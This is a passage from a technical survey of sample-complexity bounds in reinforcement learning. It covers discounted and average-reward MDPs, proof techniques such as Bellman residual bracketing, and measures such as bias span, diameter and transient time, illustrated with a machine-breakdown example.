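Other proofs reach the same conclusion for oblivious sampling. Chen and colleagues credit the 2013 paper with the bound and don't mention any gaps, but they give a different proof. It uses Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how reliably data can single out one of many hypotheses. In their family of MDPs, each MDP has its own planted action, so pooling doesn't help. They show that with fewer than a constant times log(SA)/((1−γ)³ε²) draws per pair, every method for estimating Q* or finding a policy fails on some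 MDP with probability at least 1/4. Their proof requires the same number of draws from every pair and a deterministic policy.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem with random counts by comparing everything with one base MDP. In it, the first action in each state is better by 2ε than the others, which are all equally good. For each of these other actions, there is an alternative MDP in which that action is best. A learner that takes, on average, fewer than about log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) draws from that action in the base MDP will still choose the first action in the alternative with probability greater than δ. These averages all refer to the same MDP, so we can add them up even if the learner decides adaptively where to sample. However, each comparison involves only two MDPs, so the probability δ isn't divided among many wrong answers, and the bound has log(1/δ) where the oblivious one has log(SA/δ).

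Nobody has shown which logarithm is right for adaptive learners. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 4.6 and 11.5, so adaptive sampling could reduce the worst-case number of samples by a factor of at most 2.5, ignoring constants. With a million state-action pairs, the limit would be 4.

An adaptive learner might need fewer samples. Suppose only one state offers a choice, among a large number A of actions. The learner can test all of them roughly, discard the worse half, test the rest more carefully, and so on. Later tests use more samples per action but involve fewer actions, so with suitable settings the total grows with A log(1/δ) rather than A log(A/δ). With many states, the learner must also be right in all of them at once, and this method doesn't make that easier.

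### When is a problem easier than the worst case?

Zurek and Chen chose the probabilities in their family of MDPs to suit γ and ε, and there is no reason to expect a practical problem to have exactly those probabilities. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an algorithm can be minimax-optimal by sampling all state-action pairs uniformly, without taking advantage of an easy problem. Instance-dependent bounds apply to the number of samples needed for a particular MDP.

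These bounds depend mainly on the gap of an action, Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Servicing the machine in the working state has a gap of about 0.03. A deterministic policy that chooses an action with gap Δ loses at least Δ in that state. If every suboptimal action has a gap of 2 or more, any deterministic 1-optimal policy is optimal. In that case, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 makes the problem no harder, although it multiplies the worst-case bound by 10,000. A learner can save the extra samples only if it detects that it has already found the best actions.

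BESPOKE, an algorithm by Zanette, Kochenderfer and Brunskill (2019), was the first with such a guarantee for the generative model. After an initial phase, it repeatedly computes an upper bound on the loss of its current policy and chooses the draws that should halve this bound. It returns an ε-optimal policy without needing to know the gaps. According to *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023), BESPOKE has the usual cubic rate in the worst case and can need far fewer samples when the gaps are large compared with ε.

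In practice the initial phase undoes the saving. Al Marjani and Proutiere give its length as

2 × 625² × γ² S log(1/δ)/(1−γ)² draws per pair.

That is 3.5 × 10¹² draws per pair in the running example, compared with 10⁶ at the minimax rate. They also ran BESPOKE on a random MDP with two states and two actions, and the initial phase took more than 99% of the samples. To find the exact optimal policy, they had to give BESPOKE the smallest gap so that ε could be set just below it.

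Their own algorithm, KLB-TS, finds the exact optimal policy without being given any gap. It rests on a lower bound for the single MDP at hand, which uses the same divergence as the proof above. Let ω(s, a) be the share of draws that goes to each pair, and let D_ψ(s, a) be the divergence of one draw from that pair between the true MDP and an alternative ψ with a different optimal policy. Any algorithm that errs with probability at most δ needs, for small δ, an average of about T* log(1/δ) samples, where

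1/T* = max over ω of the minimum over ψ of Σ ω(s, a) D_ψ(s, a).

The learner picks the shares that best expose the alternative that is hardest to rule out. This is hard to compute, because the alternatives don't form a convex set. Al Marjani and Proutiere give two MDPs in which the same action is best, and yet that action is not the best one in the MDP halfway between them. So they replace T* with an explicit upper bound built from two kinds of cost. Write v(s, a) for the variance of V* at the next state, v_max for its largest value under optimal actions, and Δ_min for the smallest gap. Apart from terms for rare, extreme outcomes, the costs are

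(2 + 16 v(s, a))/Δ(s, a)² for each suboptimal action, and

(2 + 16 v_max)/((1−γ)² Δ_min²) for the optimal action in each state.

The 2 in each formula accounts for learning the rewards, which are unknown in this setting. Suboptimal actions need few samples because the learner has to evaluate only a single use of each. Optimal actions recur at every later step, so errors in their estimated probabilities accumulate over the horizon. For the machine, the resulting allocation is about 4% of the draws for servicing and about 48% each for running and repair.

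Problems with lower variance are easier. In the planted family the variance is about 25, a quarter of the effective horizon, and the number of samples needed to find an optimal action grows with the cube of the horizon, as before. In the earlier process, where a fresh coin toss decides the reward at every step, the variance is only 0.25, and the second formula gives a number of samples 67 times smaller at the same gap and horizon. The reduction relative to the worst-case rate grows with the horizon whenever the variance grows more slowly than 1/(1−γ).

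KLB-TS starts with one draw from each pair. It then repeatedly solves the empirical MDP, estimates the gaps and variances, and samples the pair furthest behind its estimated share. Every pair gets a minimum share to guard against misleading early estimates, and a statistical test decides when to stop. The chance of a wrong answer is at most δ for any δ, but the bound on the number of samples holds only in the limit as δ goes to zero. In the experiments, KLB-TS used far fewer samples than BESPOKE, but it exceeded its limiting bound at moderate δ and matched that bound only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴. It also requires a unique optimal policy. If two actions tie for best, Δ_min is zero and the bound is infinite, even though either action would be acceptable in an ε-optimal policy.

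Taupin, Jedra and Proutière (2022), in *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs*, address both restrictions. They accept ε-optimal policies, and their bound holds for every δ. In a linear MDP, known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. With d features, one of their algorithms needs on the order of

d (log(1/δ) + d)/(ε + Δ)² samples,

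where Δ is the smallest gap and the formula leaves out the horizon. The cost therefore depends on whichever of ε and Δ is larger, and the algorithm decides from its data when to stop. An ordinary MDP without special structure needs one feature per pair, so d = SA. The running example then has d = 1,000, and the term d² far outweighs d log(1/δ) unless δ is astronomically small. The bound is most useful when a few features describe a large problem.

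*Beyond No Regret* (2021) also lists 2020 and 2021 work by Khamaru and colleagues among the instance-dependent results for generative models. Their 2021 paper analyzes variance-reduced Q-learning, which doesn't store a model or take gaps as input. The paper measures how hard it is to estimate Q* in the given MDP, which is a different task from telling the best action from the second best.

More recent work mostly concerns learners without a simulator, for which hard-to-reach states matter as well as small gaps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounds that weight each state by how often a policy can visit it, so a near-tie between two actions has little effect on the bound if the learner almost never reaches that state. The simulator bounds can't use this weighting because their definition of ε-optimality requires a policy to be good from every starting state, including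 those the process would hardly ever reach on its own.

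## Do the discounted bounds hold for small samples, and how exact are they?

The rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) holds for every meaningful ε, including the large values that matter to a learner with few samples. Theorists needed more than a decade to prove this for the plain plug-in approach, and until 2026 the best upper bound contained more logarithms than the lower bound. For oblivious sampling, the upper and lower bounds now differ only by a constant factor, which is more than a hundred million in the running example with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99.

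### Why Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly

The hard part of the proof is the error in evaluating π̂, the optimal policy of the empirical MDP. The simulation lemma also holds with the true and the empirical MDP swapped, which gives

V̂*(s) − V^π̂(s) = γ E[ ê(s₀) + γ ê(s₁) + γ² ê(s₂) + … ], with ê = (P̂ − P)V̂* and s₀ = s.

Here E averages over runs of the true MDP under π̂. Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply directly to the one-step errors ê, because V̂* depends on the same draws as P̂.

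The machine that breaks down shows this dependence. A working machine is worth 1.56 more than a broken one. In the empirical MDP, the difference is 1.82 if ten draws contain no breakdown and 1.37 if they contain two. So the same draws determine both how often the empirical machine breaks down and how much value is lost in each breakdown.

This happens because the process can return to a state, so the state's estimated value depends on the draws from that state. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also studies problems with a fixed number of steps and separate transition probabilities for each step. There the planner works backward from the last step, so the values it uses at any step come only from draws for later steps. These values are independent of that step's draws, and the plain plug-in approach is optimal up to logarithms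 for every ε.

### One unknown number per state

For discounted problems, Agarwal and colleagues restored the independence with leave-one-out copies of the empirical MDP, called absorbing MDPs. In each copy, a chosen state s leads only to itself and has a fixed value u. The copy's optimal values, V̂ᵤ, don't depend on the draws from s, and they equal V̂* when u = V̂*(s). In the machine example, making the working state absorbing gives the broken state a value of 0.818u. With two breakdowns in ten draws, the empirical values are 7.53 for the working state and 6.16 for the broken state, and setting u = 7.53 reproduces both.

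Changing u by x changes no value in the copy by more than x, because u contributes to the other states' values only later and at a discount. We can therefore use the nearest point on a grid in place of V̂*(s) and add the distance between them to the error bound.

Chen and colleagues cover the whole range from 0 to 1/(1−γ) with n + 1 points. At a spacing of 1/((1−γ)n), the distance to the nearest point adds no more than the second term in Bernstein's inequality, which also shrinks like 1/n. With a million draws per pair in the running example, the points are 0.0001 apart. Agarwal and colleagues used a smaller grid. They first applied Hoeffding's inequality to show that V̂*(s) lies within about

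(1/(1−γ)²) √( 2 log(2SA/δ) / n )

of V*(s), and then covered only that interval. The interval shrinks as n grows, so 1/(1−γ)² points are always enough.

The proof needs Bernstein's inequality to hold at all grid points at once, so it divides the allowed failure probability among them. With m points, this adds log m to the logarithm in the bound. In the example, log m is 13.8 for the million points and 9.2 for the 10,000, while log(SA/δ) is 9.9 at δ = 0.05.

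### The sample-size barrier

If a theorem holds only for ε up to some limit, it applies only above a minimum number of samples. Azar and colleagues' 2013 bound holds for ε up to 1/√((1−γ)S). Substituting that limit into SA/((1−γ)³ε²) gives a minimum of S²A/(1−γ)² samples, or a million draws per state-action pair in the example. Agarwal and colleagues extended the range to 1/√(1−γ), which lowered the minimum to SA/(1−γ)². In the example, their theorem covers ε up to 10 and requires on the order of 10,000 draws per pair.

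This second minimum came from the way the proof handled variance. The total-variance argument limits the variance of a policy's value along runs of the same MDP, but the formula above involves the empirical values V̂* along runs of the true MDP. Agarwal and colleagues replaced V̂* with the true value V^π̂ and added the difference as a correction. This difference is the very error they wanted to bound. If x is its largest value over all states and actions, their inequality has the form

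x ≤ (main term) + αx, with α = (γ/(1−γ)) √( 8 log(8SA/((1−γ)δ)) / n ).

The inequality bounds x only if α < 1. As Li and colleagues point out, this condition forces n above the order of 1/(1−γ)². In the example with δ = 0.05, it requires 1.3 million draws per pair.

No lower bound ruled out good results with fewer samples. At the largest meaningful error tolerance, ε = 1/(1−γ), the cubic rate requires only 1/(1−γ) draws per pair, which is 100 in the example. Below that order, according to Li and colleagues, no method can reliably beat a random guess in the worst case. In the lower-bound family with one planted action, an ordinary action leads to the trap about once in 100 draws, so a learner with far fewer draws will often see no falls to compare across actions.

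Before 2020, nobody had proved that the rate holds between 100 and 10,000 draws per pair. With 1,000 draws, for instance, it would give a loss of at most about 32 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Breaking ties at random

Li and colleagues covered the missing range by slightly changing the algorithm. They handled the variance by expanding the error repeatedly, as in the earlier argument for a fixed policy. This expansion works for one policy at a time, so they needed copies of the empirical MDP with exactly the same optimal policy. Nearly equal values do not guarantee that, because a tiny change in u can change which of two almost tied actions is better.

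They fix this by adding an independent random amount between 0 and ξ to every reward before planning. Then the best action in each state very probably leads the others by some small margin, and every copy with close enough values has the same best actions. The theorem sets ξ to a constant times (1−γ)ε/(SA)⁵. In the example, ξ is on the order of 10⁻¹⁷, so small that adding it to a reward near 1 in standard double precision would leave the reward unchanged. Li and colleagues note that any fixed power from the first upward also works, and the first power gives about 10⁻⁵. The perturbation requires no additional samples.

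They also analyzed conservative planning, which leaves the rewards unchanged. It draws one random threshold between 0 and ξ, then picks the lowest-numbered action in each state whose estimated value is within that threshold of the best. The threshold is unlikely to fall very close to the gap between two actions' values, so small changes in the estimates usually don't change the choice. Both versions reach the cubic rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

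The plain plug-in approach needs neither change. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, proved the first optimal bounds for it over the full range of sample sizes, but these bounds include a cubed logarithmic factor. Two simpler proofs from November 2026, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Zurek and Chen, reduce this factor to a single logarithm.

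Both of these proofs avoid the useless inequality by bounding the variance of V̂* along true runs directly. Let X be the largest discounted sum of these variances over all starting states. Zurek and Chen rewrite each variance with the Bellman equation for V̂*, which leaves one-step errors in the formula, and Bernstein's inequality bounds those errors by standard deviations. The result has the form

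X ≤ a + b√X,

where a is of order 1/(1−γ)² and b² is about a × log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)n). Unlike x ≤ (main term) + αx, this inequality limits X however large b is, because √X grows more slowly than X. It implies X ≤ 2a + b², and b² is no larger than a once n reaches the order of log(SA/δ)/(1−γ). The barrier at 1/(1−γ)² disappears.

The table lists the results for finding an ε-optimal policy. All of them have the rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) times the logarithmic factor shown. The last column gives the value of that factor for the running example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The minimum sizes leave out logarithms.

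| Analysis | Algorithm | Minimum total samples | Range of ε | Logarithmic factor | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | Plug-in | S²A/(1−γ)² | up to 1/√((1−γ)S) | log(SA/δ) | 9.9 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Plug-in | SA/(1−γ)² | up to 1/√(1−γ) | log(SA/((1−γ)δ)) | 14.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Perturbed rewards or conservative planning | SA/(1−γ) | up to 1/(1−γ) | log(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) | 14.5 |
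| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | Plug-in | SA/(1−γ) | up to 1/(1−γ) | log³(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) | about 3,050 |
| Chen and colleagues | Plug-in | SA/(1−γ) | up to 1/(1−γ) | log(SAn/((1−γ)²εδ)) | about 37 |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | Plug-in | SA/(1−γ) | up to 1/(1−γ) | log(SA/δ) | 9.9 |

### Bellman residual bracketing

Zurek and Chen had to remove the grid to get the result in the last row. Their method, Bellman residual bracketing, applies Bernstein's inequality to three value functions for each state-action pair, no matter how long the horizon or how small ε is.

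Suppose first that the empirical MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't use action a in state s. Deleting a from s then leaves V̂* unchanged. The optimal values after the deletion don't depend on the draws from (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies to them directly.

Otherwise a is the only best action in s, and forcing the learner to take a there leaves V̂* unchanged. Let û = V̂*(s), and let V̂ᵤ again be the optimal values in the copy where s is worth u. Define two functions of u,

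φ(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − PV̂ᵤ and φ̂(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − P̂V̂ᵤ,

where PV̂ᵤ and P̂V̂ᵤ are the average values of the next state after (s, a), under the true probabilities and the observed frequencies. These are Bellman residuals: they measure how far u is from solving the Bellman equation at s. Since û solves the empirical equation, φ̂(û) = 0. Subtracting one function from the other gives

φ(u) − φ̂(u) = (P̂ − P)V̂ᵤ, and at u = û this becomes φ(û) = (P̂ − P)V̂*.

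So the one-step error we want to bound is simply φ(û).

Both functions are strictly increasing, because when u rises by x, the first term rises by x/γ, while the average value of the next state rises by at most x. Let u₀ be the point where φ is zero, and pick endpoints u₋ and u₊ around it with φ(u₋) = −B and φ(u₊) = B. If an endpoint would fall outside the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), the proof uses the nearer end of that range. The draws from (s, a) don't enter φ, so they don't affect the endpoints. φ contains the true probabilities, so the learner couldn't compute the endpoints, but only the proof needs them.

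Bernstein's inequality therefore applies at both endpoints. If B is large enough, the error (P̂ − P)V̂ᵤ is at least −B at u₋ and at most B at u₊, with high probability. Then

φ̂(u₋) ≤ −B + B = 0 and φ̂(u₊) ≥ B − B = 0.

Since φ̂ is increasing and equals zero at û, this means û lies between u₋ and u₊. φ is also increasing, so φ(û) lies between −B and B, which is the bound we wanted.

Suppose a thousand draws from the working machine contain 110 breakdowns, and the repair frequency is exactly right. Then φ(u) = 0.129u − 1.111, which is zero at the true value of 8.59. For a failure probability of 5%, Zurek and Chen's formula gives B = 0.105, so the endpoints are 7.78 and 9.41. The empirical value û is 8.47, well inside them. The one-step error φ(û) is −0.015, which matches the direct calculation because the breakdown frequency is 0.01 too high and each breakdown lowers the value by 1.54 in the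 empirical model.

Choosing B takes care because its formula uses the variance of the next state's value at u₀, while Bernstein's inequality at an endpoint uses the variance at that endpoint. If two points are x apart, every value in the copy differs by between 0 and x, so the standard deviations differ by at most x. But φ can rise by as little as x(1−γ)/γ between the points. In the example, x could be 99 times the change in φ. A proof that allowed for this would need on the order of 1/(1−γ)² draws per pair, which is the old barrier.

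Zurek and Chen avoid this by comparing the variance with φ directly. Let m be the average difference at the next state. Numbers between 0 and x with mean m have variance at most m(x − m), and φ rises by ((x − m) + (1−γ)m)/γ. A small rise requires m to be close to x, which also makes the variance small. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore at most γ/(2√(1−γ)) times the change in φ. This reduces the factor from 99 to about 5, and on the order of 1/(1−γ) draws per pair are enough.

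### Theorem 4.1

The result is Zurek and Chen's Theorem 4.1. Take n draws from every state-action pair. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy whose value in the empirical MDP is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the optimum from every state loses at most

η = 37 √( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³n) )

in the true MDP, and the largest error in Q̂* is also at most η. Setting η = ε and solving for n gives a total of

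SA × 37² log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, rounded up to a whole number of draws per pair. This holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). It covers all nearly optimal policies at once, including randomized ones, so the learner may use any planning method that is accurate enough. According to Chen and colleagues, who allow the same planning error, value iteration gets there in on the order of log(n/(1−γ))/(1−γ) rounds.

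Removing the grid makes little difference at a fixed discount factor, since even 10,000 grid points only about double the logarithm. It matters much more for average rewards, where proofs use an effective horizon that grows with the number of samples.

### What "up to constant factors" hides

For the running example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in Theorem 4.1 is log(320,000), or about 12.7. The theorem then asks for

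1,000 × 1,369 × 12.7 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ samples,

or 17 billion draws per pair. In Zurek and Chen's lower bound, a loss of 1 again means setting ε = 27, which gives

(1,000/96) × (10⁶/27²) × log(2,500) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁵ samples,

or 112 draws per pair. The upper bound is about 155 million times the lower one. That ratio is the product of 37², 96 and 27², multiplied by another 1.6 because the logarithms contain different constants.

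Chen and colleagues' lower bound is stronger here. With its constant filled in, it requires more than

log(SA/4)/(4096(1−γ)³ε²)

draws from every pair. In the example that is about 1,350 draws per pair, or 1.35 million in total. The upper bound is still 13 million times larger.

Much of the factor 37² comes from steps that keep the proof short. For the error in evaluating π̂, Bernstein's inequality for a fixed function has a 2 under the square root, bracketing turns it into 32, and the variance bound multiplies that by 9 to give 288. Evaluating the true optimal policy needs no bracketing, so its error has only 18 under the root. Zurek and Chen round the 18 up to 288, so the two errors together have 1,152 under the root when they could have had 450. This rounding makes the required number of samples 2.6 times larger. Zurek and Chen say they did not try to optimize the constants in their average-reward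 result.

In a problem this small, Theorem 4.1 is no better than a much cruder argument. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies at once also gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ draws per pair. The theorem is better for larger problems. With 1,000 states, the number of draws per pair rises almost eightfold under the cruder argument, but by less than a fifth under the theorem.

The constants in Theorem 4.1 also limit its use for small samples. Its bound η falls below 100, the largest possible loss, only after 1.7 million draws per pair, so it is uninformative between 100 and 10,000 draws, even though the proof still applies there. The old condition α < 1 required slightly fewer draws at this horizon, 1.3 million. But with an effective horizon of 1,000, α < 1 requires about 150 million draws per pair, while Theorem 4.1 becomes informative at 17 million.

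To estimate how many samples the plug-in approach needs on a hard problem, we can take an MDP from Chen and colleagues' lower-bound family with 99 rewarding states and the same best action in each. We set the probabilities so that the best action stays with probability 0.9968 and is worth 76, while the other nine stay with probability 0.9966 and are worth 75. If a wrong choice loses slightly more than 1 in value, the learner must choose correctly in all 99 states, which takes 891 comparisons between actions. If we treat the frequencies as normally distributed, the plug-in approach needs about 3 million draws per state-action pair to succeed 95% of the time.

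That is over 5,000 times fewer than in Theorem 4.1 and over 2,000 times more than in the better of the two lower bounds. Constants like 37² and 1/96 come from the proofs and do not predict how many samples a learner needs in practice. In this case the formula 1/((1−γ)³ε²), with no constant or logarithm, gives a million draws per pair and comes closer than any of the theorems.

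## Which quantity replaces the horizon when rewards are averaged forever?

The discounted bounds don't help when the goal is the highest average reward over an unlimited run. The average reward is about 1−γ times the discounted value, so an error of ε in the average reward corresponds to an error of ε/(1−γ) in the value. Substituting that error into the discounted rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) gives SA/((1−γ)ε²), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

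The bias span H can replace the horizon if the learner can always recover from a bad state. H measures how much the total reward depends on the starting state. If some mistakes are permanent, the bound also depends on a quantity called the transient time, B.

### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy π is its long-run average reward per step. With rₜ for the reward at step t,

ρ^π(s) = lim (1/T) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ] as T → ∞, with s₀ = s.

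The optimal gain ρ*(s) is the highest gain any policy can reach from state s. A policy π̂ is now ε-optimal if ρ^π̂(s) ≥ ρ*(s) − ε for every state s. No gain exceeds 1, so only ε < 1 is of interest.

The machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 and is repaired with probability 0.5 works 5/6 of the time in the long run, because breakdowns and repairs must balance: 0.1 × 5/6 = 0.5 × 1/6. Its gain is 5/6, or 0.833, from either state. Servicing it at every step would raise the working share to 0.909 but cut earnings per working step to 0.9, for a gain of 0.818, so the optimal policy still never services it.

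An owner who starts with a broken machine earns less at first but has the same gain. The bias records such temporary differences. It adds up how far the rewards run ahead of the gain or fall behind it:

h^π(s) = lim E[ (r₀ − ρ^π(s₀)) + … + (r_{T−1} − ρ^π(s_{T−1})) ] as T → ∞.

(If this sum keeps oscillating, the definition uses the limit of its running average.) When the gain is the same from every state, the bias satisfies a version of the Bellman equation without a discount factor,

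ρ + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′).

For the working state, this becomes 5/6 + h(working) = 1 + 0.9 h(working) + 0.1 h(broken), so the two biases differ by 1.67. The repair gives the same number, because it takes two steps on average and the owner loses 5/6 in each. The bias span H is the largest difference between two states' biases under an optimal policy, so here H = 1.67.

For γ close to 1, the optimal discounted value V*(s) is roughly ρ*/(1−γ) + h*(s). Even at γ = 0.9, this gives 8.61 and 6.94 for the machine, against true values of 8.59 and 7.03. As γ approaches 1, the values grow without limit, but the difference between them converges to 1.67. Zurek and Chen note in their 2024 paper on the plug-in approach that if the optimal gain is the same in every state, the optimal discounted values of any two states differ by at most 2H, whatever the discount factor. Sampling errors depend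 on how much the next states' values differ, which is why H can replace the horizon.

Several policies may share the best gain but have different spans. Suppose a shop starts with old stock that earns 1 per step and runs out with probability 0.001 at each step, after which the shop earns 0.5 forever. Throwing the stock away and earning 0.5 from the start gives the same gain, but selling it brings in an expected 500 more in total. Papers define H as the span of the policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Here that policy sells the stock, so H is 500, although the policy of throwing it away has a span of zero. Zurek and Chen (2025) show in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* that this difference can be arbitrarily large.

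### Why the bound must contain some measure of time

If we divide both of the machine's probabilities by 1,000, it breaks down with probability 0.0001 and comes back with probability 0.0005. It still works 5/6 of the time and has the same gain. But estimating that gain to within about 0.01 now takes 2.3 million draws from each state, compared with 1,900 for the original machine, because breakdowns and repairs are so rare. Slowing the machine further can make this number as large as we like, so no formula containing only S, A, ε and δ can give the number of draws needed. The span does change with the slowdown, rising from 1.67 to 1,667.

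Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, built a lower bound from slow two-state components of this kind. One state earns 1, the other earns nothing, and the process switches between them with probability of about 1/D′ per step. In the rewarding state, the best action has a chance of leaving that is smaller by about 8ε/D′, which changes the gain by an amount of order ε. As with the planted action in the discounted problem, detecting the difference takes on the order of

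(1/D′) / (8ε/D′)² = D′/(64ε²) draws.

Every action in every component needs this test, so the total grows with SAD′/ε².

### Diameter and mixing time

D′ is proportional to the diameter of these problems, an older measure of time. The diameter D is the largest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for that pair:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of the minimum over π of E[ steps from s to s′ under π ].

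The machine takes two steps on average to go from broken to working and ten to go from working to broken, so its diameter D is 10. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second, which is equivalent to D being finite. The diameter cannot be very small in a large problem, because a few actions can lead to only a limited number of states in a few steps. Zurek and Chen (2026) point out that D is always at least log_A(S) − 2, which is 4 for a million states and ten actions.

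A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Suppose the machine arrives in a crate and takes one step to install. No policy leads back to the crate, so D is infinite. H is still 1.67, because installation loses only one step's earnings. In every weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from all states, since a learner can always move to a better part of the problem and the steps spent getting there don't affect the long-run average.

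The mixing time of a policy is the number of steps after which its starting state hardly matters. More exactly, it is the smallest t such that, from every starting state, the absolute differences between the state probabilities after t steps and their long-run values sum to at most 1/2. The uniform mixing time τ is the largest mixing time of any deterministic policy.

The table compares the original machine with four other problems. The reliable machine breaks down with probability 0.001 and starts working again with probability 0.5. The cycle alternates deterministically between a state that earns 1 and a state that earns nothing, and the sticky cycle stays in its current state with probability 0.001 at each step. The last column gives the number of draws per state needed to reduce the typical error in the gain to 0.01.

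| Problem | Gain | H | D | τ | Draws per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.833 | 1.67 | 10 | 2 | 1,900 |
| Reliable machine | 0.998 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Slow machine | 0.833 | 1,667 | 10,000 | about 2,000 | 2.3 million |
| Cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Sticky cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 347 | 1 or 2 |

The reliable machine has a large diameter only because a working machine takes 1,000 steps to break, and earning rewards doesn't require breaking it. The cycle has an infinite mixing time because its starting state determines every later one, but this makes it no harder to learn. Even the span H only limits how hard a problem can be and doesn't determine the number of draws. The first two machines have nearly the same span, yet one needs almost 50 times as many draws as the other.

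### How the three quantities are related

The span never exceeds the diameter D, a result that Wang and colleagues credit to Bartlett and Tewari. A learner that starts in the state with the lowest bias can reach the state with the highest bias in at most D steps on average and continue from there. On the way, its reward is below the gain by at most 1 per step, so starting in the lowest-bias state lowers its expected total reward by at most D.

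The span is also at most a constant times the uniform mixing time. After τ steps, the state probabilities from any two starting states overlap by at least half, and the part that doesn't overlap at least halves again in every further τ steps. The expected rewards at any step can differ by no more than that part. Adding up the differences gives at most

τ (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2τ.

The published constants are larger. Wang and colleagues proved H ≤ 8τ, and Zurek and Chen later reduced the 8 to 3 under the same definition of τ. The argument uses only the optimal policy, so the bound holds even if other policies mix slowly. In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2023) state the bound with factor 8 for the mixing time of an optimal policy alone.

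Neither D nor τ bounds the other, so bounds in terms of D are not directly comparable with bounds in terms of τ. The reliable machine has D = 1,000 and τ = 2, and making breakdowns rarer raises D without limit while τ stays small. The sticky cycle has D close to 1 and τ = 347, and τ grows without limit as the chance of staying put shrinks. Wang and colleagues give one example of each kind.

An upper bound in the span H implies one in the diameter D, because every problem with D ≤ 10 also has H ≤ 10. If an algorithm succeeds with a certain number of samples on every problem with H ≤ 10, it therefore does so on every problem with D ≤ 10. The reverse is false, since a guarantee for D ≤ 10 doesn't cover the reliable machine. For lower bounds, a result in D implies one in H, because any problem with D ≤ 10 on which an algorithm fails also has H ≤ 10. The strongest pair of results is thus an upper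 bound in H and a lower bound in D. For weakly communicating problems, these are of order SAH/ε² and SAD/ε², respectively.

### When mistakes are permanent

In a general MDP, the achievable gain can depend on the starting state. A policy is multichain if it has two or more separate groups of states that the process never leaves once it enters. If these groups have different gains, an early action can permanently determine the average reward.

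*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) illustrates this with a three-state example. In the starting state, a safe action leads to a state that earns 0.5 per step forever. A risky action earns 1 each time it is taken, but with a small probability, here 0.001, it leads to a state that earns nothing and has no exit. The safe action is optimal, with a gain of 0.5, while repeating the risky one has a gain of zero.

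A hundred draws from the risky action show no failure about 90% of the time. The action then earns 1 forever in the empirical MDP, so the plug-in approach recommends it and loses 0.5 per step. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 draws to see one failure, but H is still zero. The safe policy earns exactly its gain at every step, and the bias measures each state against that state's own gain, so the permanent difference between 0.5 and 0 doesn't affect it.

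H works better in weakly communicating problems because there the Bellman equation constrains every action, including the bad ones:

ρ* + h*(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h*(s′) for all s and a.

If the learner could return from both end states, though only very slowly from the bad one, the best gain would be 0.5 everywhere. The risky action earns 0.5 more than that in each step, so the expected bias would have to fall by at least 0.5 per step. The whole fall would have to come from a move with probability 0.001, so H would be at least 500. In a general MDP, this minimum fall is guaranteed only for actions that preserve the optimal gain, and the risky action doesn't preserve it.

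Zurek and Chen therefore introduced the transient time B. A state is transient under a policy if the process eventually leaves it for good, and recurrent if the process keeps coming back. B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the process reaches a recurrent state, under every deterministic policy and from every starting state. B is 1,000 in the example and zero for the original machine, whose two states are both recurrent. A finite MDP always has a finite B, and if τ is finite, B is at most 4τ. Like τ, B covers all policies, so a slow policy that nobody would use can make it large.

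Their main result for general MDPs is that a total of about

SA(B + H)/ε²

samples is enough, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do better by more than such factors in the worst case. The lower bound on the B part uses problems with H = 0, and the H part carries over from weakly communicating problems.

The hard problems consist of many copies of a small gamble. Each copy has one state with a choice and three end states, which earn 1, 0.5 and 0 forever. A safe action leads directly to the end state that earns 0.5. Every other action leaves the state unchanged with probability 1 − 1/B and otherwise leads to the best or the worst end state. When an ordinary action leads to one of these two, it is the best one with probability 1/2 − ε, so the action's gain is 1/2 − ε. For one planted action, in one of the copies, that probability is 1/2 + ε, and so is the gain.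 A learner must find this action to get within ε/3 of the optimal gain from every state.

Only draws that leave the starting state carry information. With ε = 0.05, the learner has to tell a 55% chance from a 45% one, which only just becomes possible after about 25 departures. At B = 1,000 that takes about 25,000 draws from each action, and in general the number grows with B/ε². Because the planted action could be in many places, the bound also gains a factor of log(SA), as in the discounted case. The proof covers only oblivious sampling with equal numbers of draws.

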